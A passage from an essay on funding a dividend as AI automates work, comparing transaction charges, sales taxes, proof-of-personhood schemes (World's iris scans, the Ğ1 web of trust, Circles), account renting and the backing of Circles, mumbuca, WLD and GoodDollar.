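| Owner, including profits left in the firm | 82 | 67.6 | 74.8 | 82 |

If everyone pays, the charge works like a flat 20% income tax whose proceeds are shared equally. Restoring non-owners to their former 6 would take a 50% rate. If the owners take their profits in dollars, the charge falls only on wages, and everyone gets back exactly what they paid.

The proposal exempts payments between firms from the charge. The anonymous author argues that money has to reach a person before it can buy anyone food, but a firm could buy its owner a house or a car directly. The author also predicts that the dividend will rise as AI does more of the work, because machines' transactions will generate tax. Under the exemption, though, these transactions generate no tax until someone takes the money out of the firms.

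The rule also favours automation. An employer that wants its clerk to take home 80 must pay 100, because the charge takes 20. If another firm offers a machine that does the same job for 90, the employer will choose the machine, even though the clerk would have done the work for 80. Ordinary taxes on wages have the same effect.

Lending becomes very expensive too. Someone who lends 100 delivers 80 to the borrower, and if the borrower sends back all 80, the lender receives 64. No normal interest rate makes up for a 36% loss. The author welcomes this and expects shared ownership to replace debt, but non-owners have no savings to buy a share.

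### How a tax on every sale builds up

Taxing payments between firms as well would stop owners from sheltering profits there, but it would change which firms can compete. Suppose a loaf passes through four firms, each of which needs 25 for its own work. Each firm loses 20% of what its customer pays, so it must divide its total costs by 0.8 to set its price.

| Seller | Paid to supplier | Own work | Price |
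|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0 | 25 | 31.25 |
| Miller | 31.25 | 25 | 70.31 |
| Baker | 70.31 | 25 | 119.14 |
| Shop | 119.14 | 25 | 180.18 |

The tax takes 80 of the final price of 180. A single firm that grew the wheat, milled it, baked the bread and sold it would make one sale and could charge 125. The four firms therefore have a strong reason to merge. Once they do, the tax on each loaf falls from 80 to 25, which shrinks the dividend.

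Taxing wages widens the difference. If the tax also takes 20% of pay, and workers insist on taking home as much as before, the four separate firms have to charge 225 and the merged firm 156. A merged firm that builds its own machines and employs nobody can still charge 125. Its owners pay tax only when they take out profits, and can put that off for years.

West Germany used to tax sales at every stage. In 1966 its constitutional court found that this gave an unfair advantage to firms that handled several stages themselves, and in 1968 the country switched to a value-added tax, under which each firm subtracts the tax its suppliers have already charged. At 20% of the final price, that tax would come to 25 on the loaf whether one firm made it or four. A currency could copy this, but its ledger records only payments, so firms would have to label those made for supplies and someone would have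 to check the labels.

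## Proving that each account belongs to one person

An issuer that pays a dividend in equal shares needs to know how many people are entitled to it, whether the money is newly created or comes from a fee. Someone who can open a second account can collect a second payment. Running many accounts for this purpose is called a fake-account attack, or Sybil attack.

In the small economy, each of the 100 people receives 0.35 a year from new money worth 35. Suppose only one of them opens extra accounts.

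| Accounts the cheat runs | Cheat's part of all payments | Cheat's income from them | Payment to each honest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 50% | 17.6 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 31.8 | 0.03 |

If 1% of people run 100 accounts each, they collect about half of all payments. Each non-owner still loses 0.07 a year on the money they hold, and once each cheat runs a little over 400 accounts, that loss is bigger than the dividend from a single account.

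Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to one human who has no other account. An informal note, *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, suggests judging such methods by the price of accounts. Ideally a person's first account would be free and a second would be impossible to get at any price. In practice each extra account has a price, and a cheat will keep buying them as long as an account costs less than it pays. Generous dividends are therefore harder to protect than small ones. At $1,000 a month, a fake account that survives for a year is worth $12,000, so a check that costs $100 to fool won't deter cheats.

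Governments can start from the registers they already keep of births, taxpayers and benefit claimants. The US Treasury used tax records to send most of its pandemic payments. A currency without a government behind it needs another way to establish that each account belongs to one person.

### Why remote checks are getting weaker

Online businesses usually check a new customer by asking for a picture of an identity document and a short video of the customer's face. Software can now generate both. In 2024 the news site 404 Media used a service that charged $15 for a picture of a fake identity document, and the picture passed a cryptocurrency exchange's checks. The same year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were faked.

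Puzzles that only humans can solve are running out too, since each new generation of AI models solves more. An AI model can also keep up friendly conversations with thousands of people for months, which used to be far too much work for a fraudster.

These fakes don't have to be perfect. A small dividend isn't worth a day spent forging one convincing identity, but a program that needs a few minutes and a few cents per fake can try 10,000 times and profit from the handful that get through.

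World scans people's eyes in person, the Ğ1 relies on existing members to vouch for newcomers, and Circles lets fake accounts in but limits what they can spend.

### World and the Orb

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World. People who sign up visit an Orb, a metal sphere about the size of a football, and in most countries receive some of World's token, WLD. The Orb's sensors check that the person is alive and photograph both irises. Its software turns the pictures into an iris code, a string of ones and zeros that describes the texture of the iris. Two pictures of the same eye give codes that differ in a few places, while codes from different eyes differ in nearly half. World compares the new code with everyone else's and turns the person away if it finds a close match.

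The comparison gets harder as membership grows. If two different people have a one in a billion chance of being mistaken for a match, a newcomer compared with 18 million members has a 1.8% chance of being falsely rejected. With a billion members, the chance is 63%, and keeping it below one in a thousand would require an error rate of one in a trillion. Irises contain enough random detail to make this realistic, especially when a system uses both eyes. Too many people look alike for faces to work at that scale, which is the best argument for building an unusual device instead of using phone cameras.

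After the scan, the person's phone keeps a secret number, and World adds a scrambled version of it to a public list. When the person joins an app, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the phone holds the secret number behind some entry on the list without revealing which entry. It also sends a code computed from the secret number and the app's name. The code is always the same for one person and one app, so the app can refuse a second sign-up. Different apps receive different codes, so they cannot tell that they have a member in common.

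World responds to privacy concerns by saying that it holds nothing that identifies anyone. The Orb does not ask for a name. It encrypts the photographs, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. World splits each iris code into fragments that are meaningless on their own and gives them to separate organisations, which can jointly compare codes without any of them seeing a whole one.

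This is a good answer to the fear that a database of eye data could be stolen, but a weaker one for people who want to withdraw completely. In December 2024 the data protection authority in Bavaria ordered World to offer a proper way to delete iris codes, and World appealed, arguing that its data is already anonymous. But any system that checks uniqueness has to keep some data on everyone who ever joined. If World deleted everything it had derived from a person's eyes, it could not recognise that person when they came back for a second account.

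Other authorities have been stricter. Spain's regulator ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Hong Kong's did the same in May. A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there.

By April 2026 World had verified nearly 18 million people, far more than any similar system but less than 2% of its goal of a billion. At its average pace since the public launch in July 2023, verifying the rest would take about 150 years. Tools for Humanity cut jobs in June 2026 without disclosing how many, and has struggled to show how the Orb can bring in steady revenue, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). A month later its partner, the World Foundation, raised $52 million by selling tokens that buyers could not immediately resell. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*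 (Dina, 2026) reports that the money will help expand World's identity service on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. Selling identity checks to companies is a more plausible business than handing out tokens, but it doesn't require World to pay a dividend.

People in more than 150 countries have been able to download World's identity app since October, but they still need an Orb to get its strongest credential, "Proof of Human" (EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). In practice, the system excludes anyone who lives a day's travel from an Orb.

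### Vouching for newcomers in the Ğ1

The Ğ1 needs no special hardware. It uses a web of trust, a network in which existing members vouch for others in place of a central registry. A member who vouches for someone issues a certification, a signed entry on the public ledger. Duniter's *License Ğ1* and Duniter's *Web of trust* set out the rules:

- A newcomer needs five certifications from members within two months, or has to start again.
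- A newcomer must be within a few steps of at least 80% of the well-connected members, whom the licence calls sentinels. The licence sets the limit at fewer than five steps, while the other page counts six.
- A member can have at most 100 certifications active at a time and must wait five days between issuing one and the next.
- A certification expires after two years. Members must also renew their own membership every year.

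A sentinel is a member who has received and issued a minimum number of certifications each. The minimum is the fifth root of the number of members, rounded up, so with a little over 6,000 members it is six. In the new version of the software, the fifth certification automatically starts the distance check, and a newcomer who passes becomes a member two hours later, according to Duniter's *Become member*.

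Under Duniter's distance rule, steps count only from the person who vouches to the person vouched for. Spencer971 settled on this reading after rereading the original definition, in *Clarification on the distance rule for the WOT*, a thread on Duniter's forum. A fake account that has got in can therefore certify any number of sentinels without getting closer to them. To get closer, it needs certification from the sentinels or from people they vouched for.

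If five members conspire to create fake accounts, they can add 73 in a year, because each member can certify one account every five days and each fake needs all five of them. In a network of 6,000, the fakes would receive about 1.2% of the dividends. They could then certify more fakes, but the distance rule limits this because each new layer is one step further from the sentinels, and after a few layers the newest accounts are too far away. The limits on certifications also slow an attack, which gives other members time to notice 73 unfamiliar accounts certified by the same five people.

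The rules slow cheats much more than they slow honest growth. A member who used every opportunity could issue 73 certifications a year, enough for about 15 newcomers. Yet after nine years the Ğ1 has only about 6,000 members, so its growth is limited mostly by a shortage of people who want to join and know five members well enough. The need to know five members excludes people who have few friends or whose friends have never heard of the currency. Someone who has lost a job to a machine and moved to a new town could easily be excluded.

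### Circles and the limit on fake accounts

Circles has no entry test, so anyone can open fifty accounts. Köppelmann and colleagues rely on the fact that nobody has to accept the units those accounts create.

In their example, Alice opens a second account, FakeAlice, and marks it as trusted. Bob, a shopkeeper, trusts Alice but does not know FakeAlice. Each account holds 5 of its own units, so Alice appears to have 10 to spend. To buy something for 5 with the fake money, she swaps FakeAlice's 5 units for the 5 in her real account, which she can do because her real account trusts FakeAlice, and pays Bob with her real units. She is left with 5 FakeAlice units, which Bob will not accept. Her two accounts create 2 units an hour, but only 1 an hour can reach Bob.

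The general rule covers any number of fakes. Let M be all the accounts a cheat controls, F the members who have been fooled into trusting at least one of them, and R everyone else. If the accounts in M start with only their own units, then

what M can spend in R ≤ the units held by F that R accepts

For example, Carol trusts one fake account and holds 2,000 units that other people accept. If the cheat opened the fake a year ago, it has about 8,500 units of its own and can swap 2,000 of them for all of Carol's. A thousand more fakes that Carol does not trust could not take any more from her balance. But Carol creates 24 good units a day, and the fake can take those too until she notices and withdraws her trust.

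In a currency where all units are alike, fake accounts take a little from everybody, but in Circles they take a lot from the few people who trusted them. This gives members a strong reason to be careful, and bribes have to be large because anyone who trusts a fake account puts their own balance at risk. But it also makes the most trusting members pay for the fraud, and cautious members will hesitate to trust newcomers.

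The mathematical limit on the damage fake accounts can do rises in proportion to the trust they have won. Köppelmann and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on members judging one another accurately, and on those judgments varying enough that one mistake does not spread through the network. This is the assumption that cheap AI conversation threatens most. Someone who trusts only people they have met in person faces little risk from chatbots, but someone who trusts friends from an online game may be trusting several fakes.

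The Circles team plans to give members tools for spotting suspicious accounts. Groups within Circles can also add their own checks. A group could admit only people who have passed an iris scan, which would make its shared currency safer, but whoever ran the scans would become the kind of gatekeeper that Circles set out to avoid.

### Human, unique and acting freely

The note on economic security says a dividend needs a set of keys, each held by "a unique person acting under their own agency". A system can meet some of these requirements without meeting them all. A bot fails because it is not a person, and a second account fails because its holder already has one. Someone paid to hand over their only account is a unique person who could pass an eye scan or be vouched for by friends, but they are not acting under their own agency if someone else decides what happens to the money.

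The clearest evidence comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency launched in August 2019 that paid rewards to verified people. All members had to solve picture puzzles at the same moment, so that nobody could sit the test for two accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that the test did verify humans, but hidden pools of accounts soon formed. Some pools were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most of them and at best paid participants for regularly proving that they were unique.

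Ohlhaver and colleagues found that 23 entities, fewer than 0.6% of the total, controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards by May 2022. Three of them controlled roughly a fifth of the accounts. This is almost the same result as if one person in a hundred had run 100 fake accounts, except that these accounts had real people behind them. Idena responded by linking rewards to the coins each person had staked, which gave up some of the equality the test was supposed to protect.

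Renting accounts does a different kind of harm from faking them. In the small economy, suppose 40 non-owners each sell their yearly dividend of 0.35 to a buyer for 0.20. The buyer makes 6 a year, three times a worker's wage. The number of accounts has not changed, so everyone else still gets the full 0.35 and the whole loss falls on the 40 sellers, who probably needed cash soonest or couldn't use the software. Defenders could fairly say that people also sell future income when they take out a loan, and that 0.20 is better than nothing. But the terms are poor, and if most recipients accepted them, the dividend would create a new class of owners.

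In 2023, traders in China were offering World accounts verified in poorer countries for $30 or less, and in 2024 Singapore's police investigated seven people over the buying and selling of accounts. World has since added a face check on the phone that is meant to confirm that the person using an account is the one the Orb scanned. This makes it harder for a buyer to pay once and then use the account without the seller.

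It would also help if people could always return to the scanner and take back an account they had sold. Buyers would then have no reason to pay much up front, just as a secret ballot gives people no reason to buy votes they can't check. But a puppeteer can get around this by paying a little after each check, as puppeteers did on Idena, so that participants come back for the next payment. More frequent checks would only lead to more frequent payments. Scanners also can't detect an employer or relative waiting outside to pressure the participant.

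### Brazil and payment for scans

People can lose their freedom of choice even before the scan, when they decide whether to have one. In São Paulo, more than 400,000 people let World scan their irises for 300 to 700 reais each, according to a city council inquiry described in *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris* (Albuquerque, 2026). At the 2025 minimum wage, that was between a fifth and nearly half of a month's pay for a scan that took a few minutes.

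In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended payments of any kind for iris scans but did not ban the scans. It argued that consent must be free and informed, and that many people had consented only because they needed the money. Tools for Humanity appealed, and the ANPD rejected the appeal in February (Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2025)). In March the company tried to replace consent with fraud prevention as its legal basis for handling the data, and the ANPD refused that too.

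In May the company proposed a scheme in which people would get nothing for their own scan. From the day after the scan, they could invite friends and receive WLD for each one who was scanned. The authority's technical staff thought this broke the link between the payment and the consent. Sabbat (2025), the director in charge of the case, disagreed in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, because people would still receive WLD only when someone new handed over their biometric data. The board kept the ban in place on 6 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

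In July 2026, São Paulo's prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud company. They allege that World kept offering rewards inside its app after the order, and that it put its scanning sites near metro stations and in poor districts on the edge of the city. They want the data permanently deleted and at least 240 million reais in collective damages, or about 600 reais for each person scanned.

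The Brazilian reasoning counts against any dividend that begins with a voluntary scan. Sabbat cites a fellow director, Miriam Wimmer, as saying that the more financial pressure people are under, the less their consent counts. On this view, the consent of people who have lost their wages to automation would count least, because they would be under great pressure. A monthly payment for life would also be a much stronger inducement than a one-off 700 reais. World could answer that refusing to pay poor people for a scan protects their privacy but leaves them without the money, and many of those who queued would probably agree.

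A legislature could avoid the question of consent by making the check a legal condition of the dividend, just as many countries already require an identity number for benefits. Someone who objected to the scan would then have to give up the income, unless the law offered another way to prove who they were.

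## Why anyone accepts the money

A system can limit each person to one dividend by scanning irises or requiring five friends to vouch for each newcomer, but the dividend becomes income only when someone sells real goods for it. The estimate that new Circles would cover about 9% of members' spending assumed that people already used the currency for everything they bought. Supporters of a new currency must first persuade sellers to accept it.

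Suppose ten people start a currency, and each receives 10 units a month and spends them all on bread and vegetables. The baker sells 60 units' worth and the gardener sells 40, so at the end of the month they hold all the units and the other eight have none. If those eight can cut hair, mend bicycles or teach the baker's children, the baker and gardener can spend their units on these services. If the eight offer nothing the baker wants, the baker will hold 120 units after two months and will probably stop accepting them.

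Backing is whatever gives the baker a reason to keep accepting the units. An organisation may promise to exchange them for national money, funded by donations. A government may make the same promise, funded from public revenue and backed by a reserve. Other members may sell things the baker wants, or the baker may expect to resell the units to somebody who thinks their price will rise. Governments can also accept a currency for taxes, as the town of Wörgl did, but a volunteer network can't do this because it doesn't collect taxes.

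### Euros for Circles in Berlin

Circles opened in October 2020, and more than 20,000 people, many of them cryptocurrency users, registered in the first week. Activists and programmers formed a cooperative, Circles Coop, to build a local economy around the currency in Berlin. From July 2021 it let selected businesses exchange Circles for a fixed amount of euros each month. The euros came from Martin Köppelmann, who started Circles and founded the blockchain company Gnosis, according to *Circles Coop* (Merk, 2026).

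Shops can also exchange Chiemgauer for euros, but the euros come from a different source. Someone pays a euro for each Chiemgauer that enters circulation, and that euro is available when a shop wants to make the exchange. Circles members create their units for free, so the cooperative needed outside money for every euro it spent buying units back. If it had paid 10 cents a unit and 2,000 members had each spent 720 units a month in the shops, this would have cost about €1.7 million a year.

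The monthly limit kept the cost down, but it also capped what the dividend could buy. A café that may exchange 1,000 units a month and can spend another 200 with other members has no reason to accept more than about 1,200, however many units its customers have.

Avanzo, Criscione and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income in a Blockchain-Based Community Currency*, followed payments from 16 October 2020 to 21 March 2023. Their data covers 31,035 transactions and all 5,151 accounts linked to the Berlin shops by a chain of payments. Some of the accounts may belong to people outside Berlin. They split the data into two periods of similar length at 10 January 2022.

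| | Until January 2022 | From January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that traded | 3,977 | 1,991 |
| Trading partnerships | 8,879 | 4,262 |
| Payments | 19,066 | 11,969 |
| Circles spent | 652,989 | 1,647,143 |
| Average payment, in Circles | 34 | 138 |

The number of users fell by half. Only about 820 of the 5,151 accounts traded in both periods. About four fifths of the early users had stopped, and about 1,170 new ones had joined. The number of Circles spent still rose two and a half times, but the cooperative had changed the unit in the meantime. At the end of May 2022, it raised the daily payment per member from 8 Circles to 24 and introduced a 7% yearly holding charge. *Impact of a Blockchain-based Universal Basic Income Pilot* (Longo, Criscione and colleagues, 2025) describes both changes. If shops tripled their prices to match, and the payment data are in the new units, trade per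 day rose by only about a tenth. The growth in volume is therefore poor evidence that members were buying more with the dividend.

Members also seem to have left most of their money unspent. If all 1,991 accounts in the second period had collected every unit due to them, they would have created about 16 million Circles, ten times what changed hands. The true figure is lower because some accounts belonged to businesses and many people were active for only part of the time. Even so, members had far more Circles than they could spend on the goods available.

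The 18 businesses in the subsidy programme received 1,023,504 Circles, or about 44% of all spending, but this overstates what members bought there. The seven kinds of business that Avanzo and colleagues list, from cafés to a bookshop, received only about 674,000. Most of the remaining 350,000 apparently went to the cooperative itself, which was in the same group, to be exchanged for euros. If so, members' purchases from the subsidised businesses made up 29% of all spending, and well over half of that went on food and drink.

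The businesses exchanged most of the Circles they received. Only businesses in three sectors spent any within the network, and only the food businesses spent a considerable amount. A café can buy vegetables from a farm that also accepts Circles, while a bicycle shop needs parts that come from outside the network.

People paying in Circles also became much more concentrated on a few accounts. To measure this, Avanzo and colleagues square each account's number of payers, average the squares, and divide by the square of the average number of payers. The result is 1 if every account has the same number of payers and grows as a few accounts collect most of them. It rose from 7.1 to 22.4 between the two periods. A basic income can still work this way, since many people are meant to spend and few to sell, but the currency then depends on those few sellers accepting it.

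The study had no control group, and Avanzo and colleagues say they cannot tell what the subsidy caused. The shops that joined may already have been popular. Julio Linares, who co-wrote both this study and the later one by Longo and colleagues, was a founding member of the cooperative. Both studies report the pilot's failures, but in terms that a supporter would choose.

### What the Circles bought, and how the pilot ended

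Longo and colleagues surveyed 25 participants in October and November 2023, 11 of them through their businesses. Twenty said that Circles let them buy things they otherwise would not have bought, such as organic food, massages and ceramics. Most participants came from the pilot's active core, so people who tried Circles and gave up are largely missing from the sample.

The person who benefited most clearly was a 28-year-old called Maria in the study. She earned €1,500 a month in marketing until May 2023, then left her job and lived on unemployment benefit of €502 a month plus rent. She began spending more in Circles and switched from buying handmade goods to groceries. She also started helping a Berlin fashion business, MIRA, with its social media, and they planned for her to be paid in Circles. Paperwork and the end of the pilot prevented this, so she continued the work unpaid.

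MIRA, a seller, accepted Circles for three months before it joined the subsidy programme, so the promise of euros was not its only motive. It wanted to spend its Circles on graphic design, video editing and marketing, but found little of this on offer and accumulated Circles it could not use. Eddie's, a shop that had stocked MIRA's products, had already left the subsidy programme and the network because the arrangement was not sustainable for it.

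A few businesses traded with each other. Food Magic, a fermentation business, paid the ceramics shop Tinted Life in Circles for workshop plates, and the shop spent them in the network's marketplace. Food Magic's co-founder said she agreed to the deal partly because she had so many Circles. A distributor of local vegetables paid a food maker to turn unsaleable green tomatoes into jam, though the distributor's founder said it had made such deals before it used Circles. These exchanges needed no donor, but there were too few of them.

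The cooperative ran out of money and closed around the end of 2023. Its members attributed the failure to a lack of secure revenue and too few suppliers. Merk adds that it depended on a single funder whose interests were hard to reconcile with its members', and worked in a constant state of emergency. The closure is better evidence than the payment data that the promise of euros kept the pilot going, but the market days and assemblies also ended when the cooperative closed, and businesses may have missed those too.

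The Circles software survived, and Gnosis has since built a new version. A member can still create a unit every hour, but no one is committed any longer to buying the units from Berlin's cafés.

### Maricá's oil and the mumbuca

Maricá, a coastal city of about 200,000 people an hour from Rio de Janeiro, made the same kind of promise with far more income to back it. The city receives well over a billion reais a year in royalties on offshore oil and gas. In 2013 it set up a community bank and a digital currency, the mumbuca, and began paying benefits in it.

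Each mumbuca is worth one real. The city gives reais to the Mumbuca Bank, which credits recipients with the same number of mumbucas to spend in local shops. A shop can use the mumbucas it receives to pay another local business or exchange them for reais. Shopkeepers can accept mumbucas without worrying about the currency's future because the bank already holds the reais to redeem them.

Maricá originally paid separate benefits to poor households, young people and pregnant women. According to a tender document from the city government, the Prefeitura de Maricá, a later law merged them into one payment per person, the Citizens' Basic Income. Recipients must have lived in the city for some years and have a household income of no more than three minimum wages, so the payment is closer to a broad income-tested benefit than to a universal dividend.

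The payment was 130 mumbucas a month before the pandemic and rose to 300 during it. At the end of 2022, about 42,400 residents, roughly a fifth of the population, received 200 a month, then about a sixth of Brazil's minimum wage. The payments cost just over 100 million reais a year. The city planned to double the number of recipients in 2023.

Maricá has done better than Berlin at getting people to use the money. More than a quarter of residents use mumbucas in some way, according to the Jain Family Institute's *We Take Mumbucas*, and many shops have signs saying they accept them. Because the accounts already existed, the city could start a second payment to more than 20,000 self-employed and informal workers within a month of the first lockdown.

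The institute also found that 46% of all mumbucas issued between 2018 and August 2020 were still circulating in the city. The other 54% had presumably gone back to the bank for reais. The institute regards this as a considerable success, because the city wanted its welfare spending to stay in Maricá. But the 46% figure does not measure how much more money stayed in Maricá than if the city had paid recipients in reais. Recipients paid in reais would have bought some of their food in Maricá too, and a shop that changes mumbucas into reais may spend those reais in the city.

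Maricá has grown strongly, and poorer residents have shared in the growth. But this growth doesn't measure the effect of paying people in local currency either, because over the same years the city's oil revenue soared, new residents moved in, and the city made its buses free. A fair test would compare Maricá with a similar oil town that paid the same sums in reais.

The currency itself earns the city very little. If the city issues 100 mumbucas and 46 stay in circulation, the 46 reais behind them sit in the bank and earn 4.6 reais a year at 10% interest. The city could spend the 46 reais, but only once, and it could not then pay shopkeepers if they all wanted reais in the same week. Oil revenue funds the benefit, and paying it in mumbucas steers where people spend it first.

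This makes the payment reliable as long as the royalties last and the council wants to pay. But oilfields run out, and few cities have one. For most governments the equivalent would be a tax, perhaps on the profits of automated firms, and the local currency would be a way to pay out the revenue.

### What Ğ1 members sell one another

Nobody promises to exchange the Ğ1 for euros, and it has no reserve. Someone who sells honey for Ğ1 can spend the proceeds only if another person will accept them. Outside funding has helped pay for the software, but nobody has subsidised the shops that accept Ğ1.

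It has lasted more than nine years on these terms, far longer than the Berlin pilot. But the volume of trade is small. Duniter recorded its 100,000th transaction in March 2021, four years after the launch, which is about 68 a day. Membership grew from 59 to somewhat under 4,000 over those years, so members averaged roughly one payment a month, far fewer than someone who depended on the currency for groceries would make.

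ğchange, the best-known site for classified advertisements in Ğ1, had 10,000 listings by June 2020 and has since passed 15,000. That total includes requests as well as offers, and comes to two or three listings per member over the site's life. Members also trade on other sites and at regular markets, and according to Duniter, activity is richest where there are the most members. A member who lives far from the others can collect the same dividend but find almost nothing nearby to spend it on.

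*Do you trade with your friends* compared Ğ1 payments with the web of trust. It found that members mostly paid people they were already linked to, so a member's dividend mostly buys what their acquaintances make. Many links never led to a payment, though, so knowing someone well enough to vouch for them seems to make trade possible but not likely.

Sellers also limit how much Ğ1 they accept because their own bills are in euros. Suppose a beekeeper spends €3 on the jar, sugar and fuel for honey priced at €8. The beekeeper can take €5 worth of Ğ1 but needs the other €3 in euros. Someone selling a second-hand coat or an hour of French lessons can take the whole price in Ğ1, while someone selling a new phone can take hardly any of it. The dividend therefore buys mostly other people's time, garden produce and things they no longer need.

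The dividend does not raise the members' total income, because whatever they buy from one another, they have also sold to one another. The currency moves goods from members who sell more than they buy to members who buy more than they sell, and the sellers end up with balances that shrink relative to the average. Some of them accept this gladly because they like the idea. That goodwill works well when a seller accepts one payment a month, but it has not been tried at thirty.

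The case for libre money is stronger where people have time but no wages to spend. In the automated small economy, ninety non-owners have each lost their pay of 4 a year. If a cook, a carer and a carpenter among them are idle because none has money to hire the others, a shared currency lets them start work again and produce goods nobody was producing before. To replace their lost income in full, however, each would have to supply the others with 4 units' worth of goods and services a year, working by hand in competition with machines.

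### World's token and the people who buy it

People who receive World's WLD tokens can sell them for dollars on a cryptocurrency exchange and spend the dollars anywhere, so shops don't need to accept WLD. This is a large practical advantage over Circles or the Ğ1, because a person who has just had an iris scan can buy food the same day. Whether the tokens amount to an income depends on how many each person gets and what buyers will pay.

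The supply is fixed at 10 billion tokens for the first fifteen years. World reserves 75% for its "community", and the rest goes mainly to the investors and staff of Tools for Humanity. Split equally among the roughly 8.3 billion people alive, the community's 7.5 billion tokens would give each person a one-time total of 0.9 of a token. After that, World's rules allow the supply to grow by at most 1.5% a year. If every new token went to the public in equal shares, each person would get about one fiftieth of a token per year.

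People who joined early received far more than 0.9 tokens. By July 2024, over six million verified users had claimed about 211 million tokens, or roughly 35 each, according to ForkLog. By 2025 the average grant was around 50. World can give this much only because it has reached so few people. At 50 tokens each, the community allocation would run out after 150 million people, less than 2% of humanity.

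The token's price reached $3.31 on its first day of trading, in July 2023, then slipped to about $2.76 (Fortune, 2023). It touched almost $12 in March 2024. By 20 October 2026 it was at $0.59, according to EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Slides 13.44% to $0.4669 in Latest Snapshot*, and by 5 November it had fallen another 42% to $0.34, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Down 10.94% Over 24 Hours in Latest Market Data*.

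| Value of | At $2.76 (July 2023) | At $0.34 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 tokens, the average claimed by mid-2024 | $97 | $12 |
| 50 tokens, the average by 2025 | $138 | $17 |
| 0.9 of a token, an equal share for everyone alive | $2.50 | $0.31 |

A recipient who sold at once in early 2024 did well, but one who saved the tokens for hard times has lost most of their value. For the 7.5 billion tokens to provide a one-time payment of $1,000 to every living person, each token would have to be worth about $1,100. All 10 billion tokens would then be worth about $11 trillion, a third of America's yearly output.

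World also releases tokens on a daily schedule, which allows a rough estimate of yearly payments. On 24 July 2026 the total release fell from 5.1 million tokens a day to 2.9 million, and the community's share halved to 1.6 million, according to BeInCrypto. If that whole share went to the 18 million people verified by April, each would get about 32 tokens a year, worth $11 at November's price. If a billion people shared it, which is World's goal, each would get 20 cents' worth a year. Actual payments would be smaller because the same pool also pays the people who operate the Orbs.

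The dollars come from whoever buys the tokens. If holders sold all 2.9 million tokens released each day, buyers would need to spend about $360 million a year to keep the price at $0.34. In the weeks before April 2026, the World Foundation sold $65 million worth privately at about $0.27 each, according to Coinspot's *Worldcoin Cuts Token Unlocks by Nearly 50%*. That is some 240 million tokens, or 13 for each verified person. The foundation received the money from that sale, which presumably helps to pay for more scanning, while grant recipients had to find their own buyers.

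The listed company Eightco said in July 2026 that it held 302 million WLD, about 8% of the tokens in circulation and more than all six million users had claimed in total two years earlier. Its shareholders hope the price will rise. If they stopped expecting that and the company sold its tokens, the sale would lower the value of everyone's grants.

World's defenders can point out that this still transfers money to people who need it. An investor in New York who overpays for a token in effect sends money to someone in São Paulo, and no legislature has to pass a tax. For a while the sums were substantial enough by local standards to draw queues in Brazil. But investors buy the token to make a profit, and they will stop when they no longer expect one. A dividend most needs to be dependable in a slump, when speculative assets usually fall.

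WLD would have better backing if people needed it for something. If the companies that buy World's identity checks had to pay in WLD, they would buy tokens whatever they thought of the price, and the recipients' dollars would come from the sale of a useful service. Paying 18 million people $10 a month this way would take more than $2 billion a year, and World has yet to find steady revenue.

### A reserve fed by interest

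GoodDollar, a project that began in 2020 with support from the trading company eToro, tries to avoid relying on speculation. Supporters deposit digital dollars, which the system lends out. They can withdraw their deposits later, but they give up some or all of the interest, which goes into a reserve. The system issues new GoodDollar tokens against the reserve, and verified members can claim an equal share every day. Members can sell their tokens back to the reserve.

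A token therefore has some value even if no shop accepts it. That value depends on the size of the deposits. If supporters lent $10 million at 4%, the interest would be $400,000 a year, or $4 for each of 100,000 members. Paying one person $1,000 a month would take the interest on $300,000 of deposits.

Supporters give up less under this arrangement than Köppelmann did for the Berlin subsidy, since they keep their capital. But a modest income requires an enormous amount of capital, and the owners of that capital must be willing to forgo what it earns.

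### Who gives up the goods

Issuing each of these currencies took almost no time or money. The goods that recipients bought came from elsewhere, and in every case a particular group of people had to go without something.

| Currency | What recipients could get | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| Circles in Berlin | Food, crafts and services, mostly from a few shops | Mainly one donor, and the sellers left with units they could not use |
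| Mumbuca | 200 reais a month at the end of 2022 | The city, from oil royalties |
| Ğ1 | Members' time, produce and second-hand goods | Members who sell more than they buy |
| WLD | About 50 tokens by 2025, worth $17 in November 2026 | Buyers who hope to resell at a profit |
| GoodDollar | A daily share of interest | Supporters who forgo the return on their savings |

Only Maricá paid a regular sum large enough to matter to a household, and only its backer could compel payment. Oil companies owe the royalties behind its currency by law, whereas Köppelmann, the Ğ1's beekeepers and WLD's buyers were all free to withdraw their support.

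In the small economy, replacing the lost wages takes 400 units' worth of goods every year, and the ten owners now receive 800 in profits on top of their own wages. Under a donor scheme, they would have to agree to give away half of those profits. Under a token scheme, they would have to agree to spend the same amount each year on tokens they could sell only to one another. The state could fund a public reserve by taking the 400 in taxes or royalties, but then it would already have enough to replace the wages and could pay people in the ordinary currency.

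Longo and colleagues report that the Berlin cooperative's organisers reached a similar conclusion in their last assemblies. They wanted the cooperative to lend to local businesses and cover its costs from the repayments, or to buy shares in them and take part of the profits. It closed before it could try either. If it had owned part of a bakery, for example, it could have offered bread in exchange for its own money.

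## Dividends from shares and from computing power

A state can do what the Berlin cooperative hoped to do with local businesses, but on a much larger scale. A state that owns some of the machines can pay everyone a dividend in ordinary money, which shops already accept. Alaska has paid a dividend from its oil wealth every year since 1982.

### Alaska's Permanent Fund

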